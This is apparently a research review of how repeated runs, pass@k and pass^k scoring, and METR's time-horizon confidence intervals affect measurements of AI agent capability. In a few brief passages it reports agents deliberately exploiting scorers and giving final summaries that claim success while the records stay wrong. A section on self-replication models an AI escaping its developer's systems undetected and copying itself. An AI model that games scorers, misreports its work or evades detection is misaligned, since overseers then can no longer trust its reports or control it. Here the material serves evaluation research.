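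In the galaxy task, the variation disappeared when the agent received a full recipe, with every completed run matching the published model's score. Without any extra information, about nine in ten completed runs failed to do meaningfully better than a trivial guess. Randomness has much more influence when an agent must work out its own approach, as autonomy tests deliberately require.

Time limits also contributed. The unfinished runs had used up their 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and an agent that needs about ten minutes will sometimes miss a ten-minute deadline. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model roughly comparable to the largest of the Qwen models, the time limit affected its scores more than anything else they varied. Token budgets in autonomy tests could have a similar effect.

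*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest swings between runs. It tested agents on 106 office tasks, most of them needing more than 100 steps, in real business software, and gave partial credit for each requirement the agent met. On a task about repaying an employee's expenses, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68 on a task about a staff grievance. The researchers reset the software before every run, so leftovers from earlier attempts can't explain the differences. They attribute the differences to early decisions, such as which application to open first, because an agent that spends 50 steps on a bad approach may not have enough steps left to recover.

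These cases, which Shi and colleagues chose to illustrate the problem, aren't typical. Across four models, the best of three runs scored on average about 8 points out of 100 higher than a single run. If scores on a task are roughly normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 9 or 10 points, much less than a swing from 80 to 10.

Pass-or-fail scoring would have hidden even the large swings between runs. No model fully completed more than 4% of the tasks, and runs scoring 0.10 and 0.80 would both count as failures. Under such scoring, an agent can look perfectly consistent on a hard autonomy task even if it sometimes comes close to success.

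### Whether longer tasks vary more

Most of this evidence comes from mid-strength or older models on tasks that take an agent minutes. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training. A model that has memorized a solution will probably succeed more consistently than it would on a new problem.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because early differences have more time to grow. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested this on 396 tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours. They ran ten downloadable models three times per task in each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. For each model, they compared how much success rates varied from task to task among tasks that take people more than half an hour and among shorter ones. The variance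 was 2.4 to 2.6 times as large among the longer tasks for the four strongest models, but about a quarter as large for the weakest.

Task length may have little direct effect on this pattern. If a model's average success rate is p, the total variance of its pass-or-fail results is p(1 − p), which alone predicts the pattern well. MiniMax M2.5, one of the strongest models, passed 93.9% of runs on the shorter tasks and 83.2% on the longer ones, which predicts 2.4 times as much variance on the longer tasks. The measured ratio was 2.6. For the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted ratio is 0.31 and the measured ratio was 0.26. Longer tasks moved the strong models from near-certain success towards even odds, where results vary most, and moved the weak models towards certain failure. The study also estimated how long the tasks take humans and stopped each run after at most 70 steps, so its longest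 tasks didn't necessarily produce long runs.

A simple model explains why run-to-run noise could rise and then fall as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine AI models at five task lengths and found that success falls geometrically with the number of steps. If each step succeeds with probability r, a task of n steps succeeds with probability r^n. With r at 99%, an agent passes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 69-step task half the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, two runs of the same task would have different outcomes 17% of the time at 10 steps, 50% at 69 steps and about 1% at 500.

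On this model, run-to-run noise is greatest at the agent's 50% time horizon, which is the quantity METR estimates. But real tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which reduces the noise. METR's GPT-5 agent had mixed results on only about a third of tasks near its horizon of roughly two hours. Taken at face value, this means two runs of the same task would disagree at most 17% of the time, rather than 50%. That is similar to the figures for coding and web search, so there is no sign yet that run-to-run noise is far larger on multi-hour tasks. However, this evidence comes from one 2025 agent, and none of the studies above repeated multi-hour tasks with the strongest models of late 2026.

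Very long assignments may bring a different kind of noise. In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents watch recorded news, markets and social media over several simulated weeks and decide when to act. They ran each configuration three to six times on eight tasks. Among the five strongest models on each task, repeats of the same setup accounted for more variance than the choice of model or the method for waking the agent. As in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, the share of variance due to repeats depends partly on how similar the compared setups were.

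Scores varied much more from run to run on some tasks than on others. With one waking method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna averaged 11.2 points out of 100 at spotting news before markets reacted, with a standard deviation of 0.7. It averaged 43.3 at predicting which Reddit posts would become popular, with a standard deviation of 11.3. Agents on the Reddit task often decided at the start how long to sleep between checks and kept that interval for weeks. One run of Qwen3.7-plus woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38.

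Jin and colleagues distinguish the effect of a poor plan from bad luck on individual decisions, which averages out over a long task. A poor plan affects every later decision, so scoring hundreds of decisions within one run can't replace separate runs. Separate runs of such long tasks are expensive, and the researchers left out more powerful models, such as GPT-5.6 sol, when cheaper models in the same family had already used up $20 in a single run.

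## Succeeding once, on average or every time

When an agent passes some runs of a task and fails others, its score depends on how the evaluator combines the runs. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over tasks. The same set of runs can put an agent above a capability threshold on one measure and below it on another.

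### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

An evaluator could measure pass@5 by running each task exactly five times and counting the tasks with at least one pass, but an estimate from a larger number of runs is less noisy. Suppose the agent passed c of its m runs on a task, and the evaluator draws k of those runs at random. There are C(m, k) different sets of k runs. Of these, C(m − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only passes, so for that task:

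pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

If there are fewer than k failures, or fewer than k passes, the corresponding count is zero. The suite's score is the average over tasks. When k is 1, both formulas give c/m, the ordinary success rate.

For example, an agent that passes three of six runs has 15 possible pairs of runs. Three pairs contain only failures and three contain only passes, so pass@2 is 80% and pass^2 is 20%. Squaring the observed 50% pass rate instead gives a pass^2 of 25%, and subtracting the squared failure rate from one gives a pass@2 of 75%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates pass^k on average, because it allows the same run to be drawn more than once. It underestimates pass@k for the same reason. The exact formulas only work when k is no larger than m, so METR's six runs per task can't give an estimate of pass@10 without further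 assumptions.

Mark Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator of pass@k in a 2021 paper on language models that write code. A programmer can ask such a model for many versions of a short program and keep one that passes the tests. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which every customer needs the right outcome the first time. Khanal and colleagues cite a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o succeeded on a single attempt 61% of the time but on all eight attempts only 25% of the time.

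### Two agents with the same average

Imagine two agents that both have a pass@1 of 50%. The "coin-flip" agent succeeds half the time on every task. Its pass@5 is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, and its pass^5 is 0.5⁵, or 3%. The "split" agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its pass@5 is (100% + 0% + 97%)/3, or 66%, and its pass^5 is (100% + 0% + 3%)/3, or 34%. With unlimited attempts, the coin-flip agent would eventually solve every task, while the split agent would solve only two-thirds of them.

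An evaluator who put the 50% average into the formula would report 97% and 3% for both agents. The evaluator has to apply the formula to each task first and then average the results.

The split agent resembles METR's GPT-5 agent, whose results on tasks near its time horizon fell into similar thirds. METR did not say how often the agent passed the mixed tasks, and with only six runs per task, some of the consistent results may be luck, so 66% and 34% are only rough estimates of its pass@5 and pass^5. Khanal and colleagues object that a 50% horizon can't distinguish a consistent agent from an erratic one. They are right about the horizon alone, but METR's breakdown suggests that retries would have helped GPT-5 with some tasks of about two hours, though much less than the coin-flip calculation implies.

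### How large the gaps are in practice

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both measures from their ten sweeps of SWE-bench Verified. The table shows two of their results alongside those of the imaginary agents. It also includes a newer model tested in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), where agents attempted 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each.

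| Agent | Tries | Success on one try | Success on at least one try | Success on every try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip agent | 5 | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Split agent | 5 | 50% | 66% | 34% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

If the capability threshold were a 50% success rate, DeepSWE-preview would be below it on one try, but above it if it had to succeed at least once in five tries. Devstral-2 would be above it on one try, but just below it if it had to succeed all five times.

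The coding agents are more like the split agent than the coin-flip agent. If every task had been equally hard for DeepSWE-preview, its 34.4% success rate would have given a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The gap also depends on the scaffold. Going from one try to five added 12.7 points to Devstral-2's score in nano-agent, but 24.9 points in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, the largest gain in the experiment.

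Stronger models can differ a lot in consistency even when their average success rates match. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3% of its runs and Kimi-K3 57.4%, which is a tie given the standard errors. The standard errors also show how much success rates varied between tasks, which implies that two runs of the same task ended differently about 7% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and 26% for Kimi-K3. On most tasks, GPT-6 Astra must therefore have passed nearly every time or failed nearly every time, like a more extreme version of the split agent. Kimi-K3 succeeded on all 20 tries for only 17.6% of tasks. Claude Opus 5, which had the best average at 66.5%, did so for 47.5%. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customers, whose replies could change from run to run.

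### When one success is enough

Pass@k is the right measure when failed attempts do little harm and someone can recognise a successful one. A person who makes 100 attempts but can't tell a good result from a bad one has to pick at random, and does no better than with one attempt.

Large k also gives earlier warning. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that abilities which appear only in favourable conditions may soon become widespread, so evaluators should look for the best an agent can do as well as its average. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where to find some credentials. The attempt cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking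 whether Apple had finished its review.

One success like this proves the job is feasible, but it is weak evidence about a typical attempt, as Kapoor and colleagues accept. They recommend also reporting pass@k for a large k, or the success rate for a given budget. The success rate for a given budget seems more useful for safety decisions, because how many attempts an attacker makes depends on what each one costs.

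Further training may turn occasional success into regular success. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on tasks of this kind, its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions and found that pass@20 hardly changed, and that the training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do sometimes. A developer that had looked only at pass@1 before training would have underestimated how many tasks were within reach. But Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after training, so a low pass@k does not prove that the next version will be safe.

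*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) treats pass@k at large k as a test of whether a model can solve a task at all. This is reasonable only if the scorer is nearly perfect. If a scorer wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, an agent with no ability at all has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 tries. Evaluators need to check the successes by hand, especially because agents sometimes exploit scorers deliberately.

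### When every attempt has to succeed

Consistency matters more when one failure ends the attempt or goes unnoticed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that it also matters more as agents become more autonomous. An agent that fails unpredictably 10% of the time may still be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but it could be unacceptable working alone. They add that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails equally often but at random, because people can identify those tasks and guard against the failures.

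Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of GAIA's 165 questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Every model had fairly low consistency. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can find more routes to a solution. But smaller models may also score well because they fail more tasks on every run. The consistency measure is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only consistent success.

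Unreliability is a good reason not to deploy an agent, but it isn't much evidence that the agent is safe. A company that issues refunds through a chatbot needs nearly every refund to be right, while a criminal with a stolen copy of a model may be satisfied with one success in ten. A developer that argues its model is too unreliable to be dangerous has to explain why the person or agent causing the harm couldn't try again.

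Such an argument is strongest for failures that nobody notices. Shi and colleagues describe an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, that entered a bill with the wrong date. It noticed the mistake and tried to fix it, but never checked whether the fix had worked. Its final summary gave the right date, while the bill still had the wrong one. Retrying doesn't help here because the agent has no reason to retry. Li and colleagues found that in about 10% of failed runs, on average across models, the agent's main error was changing a record incorrectly, sometimes while reporting success.

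### Self-replication and AI research

Replication involves both kinds of situation. An agent that needs a server could apply to many providers, and a rejection does it little harm. It can also easily check whether the copy runs. Pass@k with a large k fits this stage, and a low pass@1 gives little reassurance. An agent with a 5% chance of success per try has a 74% chance of failing all six runs in a test, but a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

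Leaving the developer's systems without being noticed could be much harder if the first slip sets off an alarm. An agent that avoids detection at each step 98% of the time would get through 50 independent steps only 36% of the time. This low success rate supports a safety claim only if the alarm works and people act on it. If failed attempts go unnoticed, the agent can keep trying, and pass@k becomes the relevant measure again.

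After an AI escapes, the average number of successful attempts to copy itself may matter most. If each copy makes n attempts before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, it produces n × p new copies on average. The number of copies tends to grow when this average is above one. For example, thirty attempts with a 5% chance of success produce an average of 1.5 new copies, even though 95% of attempts fail.

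In AI research, many ideas are easy to test. If an agent proposes 20 changes to a training program and one makes it faster, a timing test can identify that one, and testing the other 19 uses only some computing time. When agents try to reproduce published research, their results vary widely between attempts. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), which uses astrophysics papers, each of the seven models did significantly better on its best attempt than on average. In *PaperBench* (2025), which uses AI papers, one agent scored 31%, 15% and 18% in three runs on the same paper.

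Repeated attempts help less when research is expensive or hard to check. A developer can't repeat its largest training run 20 times, and a hidden bug can make a bad idea look good and mislead later work. METR notes that some tasks, where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify, are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. A model could therefore greatly speed up some parts of AI research while people still had to do others.

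An evaluator could measure the value of retries more directly by letting the agent make several attempts and submit only the one it judges best. The result would depend on how well the agent judges its own work as well as how well it does the task. For most research tasks, this would be more informative than either pass@k, which assumes perfect judgment, or pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed.

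### When attempts fail together

Calculations from a single success rate, such as the 99.4% above, assume that attempts are independent. Evaluators try to keep them independent in tests. Li and colleagues, for example, restored the original database before each attempt so that changes from one would not affect the next. But runs on the same day can still share an overloaded server or a broken tool, and real-world attempts can all face the same obstacle, such as a security update that blocks the agent's only method.

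Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on good days and 20% on bad days, and half of all days are good. Its pass@1 is 50%. If its five tries fall on separate, unrelated days, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 3% chance of succeeding every time. If all five fall on the same day, it has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once and a 16% chance of succeeding every time. When tries share a cause of failure, retries help less, and succeeding every time is more common, than a formula that assumes independence predicts. An evaluator who uses that formula to extrapolate from pass@1 may therefore overestimate a threat that needs only one success and underestimate one that needs many in a row.

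Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that make retries more valuable. If exactly one of two routes works, an agent that picks a route at random each time has a 75% chance of succeeding within two tries, but one that remembers its first failure will take the other route and is certain to succeed. Tests whose runs share no memory would miss this. Defenders can also learn between attempts and make retries less valuable, for example by closing the account the agent was using. Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent runs to future work. An evaluator would have to simulate the retries to know which effect was stronger.

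The same problem arises when someone multiplies the success rates of separate steps. Shi and colleagues calculate that an agent which passes each of 12 checks 95% of the time would complete the whole task only 54% of the time, and they describe near-zero completion rates on their own tasks as mathematically inevitable. This reasoning holds only if the checks are independent, but in one of their examples, four checks failed only because the agent had earlier set up a client as a person instead of a company. When failures cluster like this, the agent completes more whole tasks than multiplication predicts from the same average.

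Multiplying the pass rates for separate milestones could produce a very large error when measuring dangerous abilities. If an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, multiplication gives it a 0.01% chance of passing all four. But if one underlying skill decides all four results, the true chance could be as high as 10%. A developer should test the whole chain of milestones wherever it safely can.

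### Why 99% reliability is hard to measure

Some threats and some research work depend on near-perfect reliability, but METR reports time horizons only for success rates of 50% and 80%. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, while its whole suite has about 230.

The figure of 300 comes from the same calculation as the 299 straight failures needed to bound a success rate below 1%, with passes and failures swapped. If the agent fails once, the evaluator needs 473 tasks in total. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% clearly meets the standard, but it has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 tasks.

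The tasks have to be diverse because a rare failure may come from one unusual kind of task. If the suite has none of that kind, the agent could pass every task and still fail regularly in use. METR adds that tasks for measuring a 99% horizon would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure reliably how long humans take on them.

Mistakes in the tasks are an even bigger obstacle. If 2% of tasks are broken or unfair, a perfect agent can score no more than 98%, and METR would estimate the 99% horizon of every model as zero. The share of faulty tasks has to be far below 1%, so even three in a suite of 230 would be too many. METR has already had to remove seven from its suite. Other benchmarks have much worse problems. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

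METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at about the same pace. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because METR calculates both of those horizons from the same fitted curve.

Showing that an agent falls short of 99% reliability is much easier. Two failures in 20 independent tasks would be enough, since an agent that met the standard would fail at least twice less than 2% of the time. But two faulty tasks could produce the same result. A developer that sets its capability threshold at near-perfect reliability could therefore keep finding its models below the threshold long after they had crossed it.

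## How time-horizon intervals are built and why they widen for the strongest models

The upper limit of METR's intervals has ranged from less than three times the lower limit to more than twelve times. The widest intervals are for the strongest models, mostly because METR's suite has had so few tasks that those models fail.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR adopted its 228-task suite, called Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It has 157 tasks from HCAST (a collection of software, machine-learning and security problems), five AI research problems from RE-Bench, and 66 very short tasks. The tasks are grouped into families of between one and 20.

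METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, who average about five years' relevant experience, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, typically with about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits data that vary by multiples. For example, successful attempts of two, four and eight hours would give a task length of four hours.

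The agent then attempts every task six times, although METR described eight runs as typical in March 2026. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks has as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

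Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply a slope of roughly 0.6. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. If the slope were 1, it would be three hours.

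Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon more formally as the task length at which the agent's success rate, averaged over all tasks of that length, equals p. This definition only works if average success always falls as tasks get longer. They also point out that the calculation never uses a model's release date, so the exponential growth in METR's chart is a pattern in the data rather than an assumption of the method.

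### Resampling families, tasks and runs

METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the existing task suite to imitate drawing a new one. The bootstrap starts with about 80 task families and draws the same number at random with replacement, so some families appear several times and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family, and runs within each task, in the same way. It recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the new value of h. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded values form the interval.

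Drawing whole families first keeps related tasks together, so the spread of results reflects how much the estimate depended on any one family.

The interval therefore describes how much the estimate might change with new task families, tasks and runs. Repeating the test on the same tasks should change the estimate much less. METR has some evidence on this from January 2026, when it moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and compared results for five models on the old suite of 170 tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes to 270, a change far smaller than the width of its interval, which ran from 104 to 1,285 minutes. The largest changes were about a third, down for GPT-4o and up for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These changes partly reflect the new software, since GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 scored significantly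 better under Vivaria.

### The published intervals

The table gives METR's estimates for six models. The first six rows come from its January 2026 release, and the last row is from March 2026.

| Model | Tasks in suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ estimate | Estimate ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 228 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.0 | 2.2 |
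| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 228 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| o3 | 228 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 228 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 5.5 | 2.3 |

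For each of the first four models, the lower limit is about half the estimate and the upper limit is about double it. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite was more than four times the estimate. METR first published that limit in 2025 as 20 hours 25 minutes, and the small difference from the January figure probably comes from randomness in the resampling.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026 and corrected its curve-fitting on 3 March. Its note later that month gives the corrected estimate as 11 hours 59 minutes. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published two days after the correction. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. The January rows predate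 the correction, so their estimates for recent models are probably somewhat high compared with the last row.

### Why the upper limit stretches

Tasks that an agent nearly always passes provide little information about where its success rate drops to 50%. In the logistic model with a known slope, the information from one run about h is proportional to p(1 − p), which is also the within-task variance. The next table applies this to an agent like Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6.

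| Human time for the task | Predicted success | Information per run, compared with a 12-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 7% |
| 10 minutes | 93% | 27% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 60% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 90% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 100% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 93% |
| 120 hours | 20% | 64% |

These figures overstate how useful the shorter tasks are, because METR has to estimate the slope as well as the horizon. To estimate both, it needs tasks much longer than the horizon as well as shorter ones. Observing this agent's success rate fall to 20% would require tasks of about 120 hours, but METR's suite had none over 30 hours.

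The task suite had few tasks near that length. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, 66 were very short, and the other 131 lay in between. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, solved ten some of the time, and never solved the other five. About half therefore had mixed results, compared with the third that METR found for GPT-5 near its own horizon, so run-to-run noise may have contributed more to this estimate.

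A shallow slope makes the effect of the shortage worse, because it turns a small error in the success rate into a large error in the horizon. If the agent's true success rate on 12-hour tasks is 60% instead of 50%, its horizon is about 24 hours instead of 12 when the slope is 0.6, compared with 18 hours when the slope is 1.

Errors of ten points are quite likely with so few tasks. An agent with the split agent's pattern of results on 31 independent long tasks, with six runs each, would have an interval of about ±15 points. At a slope of 0.6, that is a factor of 2.8 in the horizon in each direction. The actual interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is tighter than this below the estimate and much wider above it, because many successes on shorter tasks constrain the lower limit, while only failures on long tasks can constrain the upper one.

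Those failures can easily drop out of a bootstrap resample, which leaves out any given task family about 37% of the time. If all of an agent's failures on long tasks came from three families out of 79, about 4.7% of resamples would contain none of them. In those resamples, the fitted curve would fall very slowly and cross 50% far beyond the longest task. Only 2.5% of resamples lie above the upper limit of a 95% interval, so these would determine the limit.

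The 66-hour upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. It depends on the logistic curve keeping the same shape at task lengths where METR has no data, and other reasonable curves give different limits. The figure is safer to read as a sign that the suite could not set an upper bound on the model's time horizon than as a measurement of how capable the model might be.

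### How METR raised the ceiling

Time Horizon 1.1 was METR's first attempt to fix this. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Since the model was the same, this is good evidence that the shortage of long tasks had caused much of the width. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than before, and it estimated the rest. The improvement also didn't last, because within about a month METR published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 with an upper limit 5.5 times the estimate.

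The new suite also changed the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR said that the new estimates generally lay within the old intervals, which was true of six of the seven models for which its table gives both figures. The exception was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes was below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0. This is a weaker test of the intervals than it seems, because 155 of the 170 old tasks stayed in the suite, some in revised form. An entirely new set of tasks would probably have changed the estimates more.

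On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results, along with a warning about measurements above 16 hours. The longest tasks in the suite were less than twice that long. For a while METR relied on smaller sets of hard tasks. When it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release that September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, which is far too few for a narrow interval. One of the five was a limited-budget version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

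The November 2026 update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Using these tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on work with checkable answers, and that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes the strongest models as able to finish tasks that take people about a working week, which is longer than 27 hours. The two descriptions don't necessarily conflict, because an agent can sometimes finish tasks well beyond its 50% horizon.

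Harder tasks add more failures to the data used to fit the curve, which should make the upper limits less dependent on extrapolation. The task lengths remain uncertain, however, because the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, as Faisal reports. For work that needs judgment, METR uses grades instead of a time horizon. Newsroom America reports that models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing new evaluations within a year.

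At the current pace, doubling the length of the longest tasks keeps them ahead of models for only about 3.6 months, and each doubling costs more than the last. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would easily cost more than a million dollars.

Cotra raises a more basic difficulty: beyond some length, tasks may stop getting harder as they get longer. Debugging one failing test takes an hour and can't usefully be split among several people, but a month-long project can be split, and a project of several years almost always is. METR already excludes obvious cases by counting a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But if most long software projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make steady progress on a project of any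 size. Its success rate would then hardly fall as tasks got longer, and the 50% point would mean little. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way will fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that understanding might itself take two months.

### The width in months

An interval on a time horizon can be converted into months of progress. If horizons double every D months, an interval from L to U covers D × log₂(U/L) months. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months at the November rate. The January interval for GPT-5 covers about seven months, and the one for o3 covers about five.

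Of those 13 months of progress, about four lie below the 12-hour estimate and nearly nine lie above it. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 66 hours, it would have expected from the central estimate to have about nine months to prepare stronger safeguards, but the data could not rule out that the model had already reached the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, so several new models could appear in the time that one interval spans.

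The conversion depends on the growth rate, which is also uncertain. In its January release, METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the same interval would cover about 23, 16 or 11 months. Changing the task suite had by itself shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Even so, METR knows the growth rate of time horizons much more precisely than the time horizon of any one model. Its interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, a factor of 1.5. Models tested on the same suite share much of the error, so it largely cancels out of the growth rate. It doesn't cancel when a time horizon is compared with a fixed threshold, where a twofold error shifts the estimated crossing date by one doubling time.

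The November results allow a rough check on the February estimate. Counting back nine months from 27 hours, at one doubling every 3.6 months, gives just under five hours for the strongest public models in February 2026. If the 27-hour model came out two months before the update, the result is about seven hours. Both figures are much closer to the lower limit for Claude Opus 4.6 than to the estimate of 12 hours, which suggests that values in the lower half of the interval were plausible. This doesn't prove that the February estimate was too high, because the two suites contain different tasks and a new model can be ahead of the trend when it appears.

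Forecasters still reacted to the February estimate. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. After the result for Claude Opus 4.6 and reports of agents completing very large software projects, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although it comes from the new suite.

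The gap between test tasks and ordinary work could represent even more months of progress than the interval does. Faisal describes an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam of internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimated horizons on real work of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months. The ratios are rough because they compare different kinds of work and depend on extrapolation.

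## What re-analyses of the time-horizon data change

METR's intervals show how much a time horizon might change with a different sample of tasks. To calculate them, METR assumes a shape for the success curve and treats the time each task takes a person as known. Several researchers have reanalyzed METR's data and varied these two assumptions. Their estimates of how fast time horizons have been growing mostly agree, but their estimates for a single model can differ by a factor of two.

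The most detailed re-analysis is METR's own March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, by the statistician Alexander Barry. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon. The assumptions affected this model's estimate most because so few tasks were hard enough for it. The shared-slope figure without a noise correction is calculated from the note's percentages.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
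|---|---|
| None (corrected fit, all tasks) | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 h |
| Use one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use one slope and correct for noise | 7 h 51 min |
| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Use private tasks only and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Every change lowers the estimate. All of these figures are inside the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the last is almost at the lower limit, and two similar combinations in the note are just below it, at 5 h 13 min and 5 h 9 min. Each alternative estimate would also have its own wide interval, so the model's true horizon could plausibly have been shorter than 5.3 hours.

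### Why failing easy tasks lengthens the horizon

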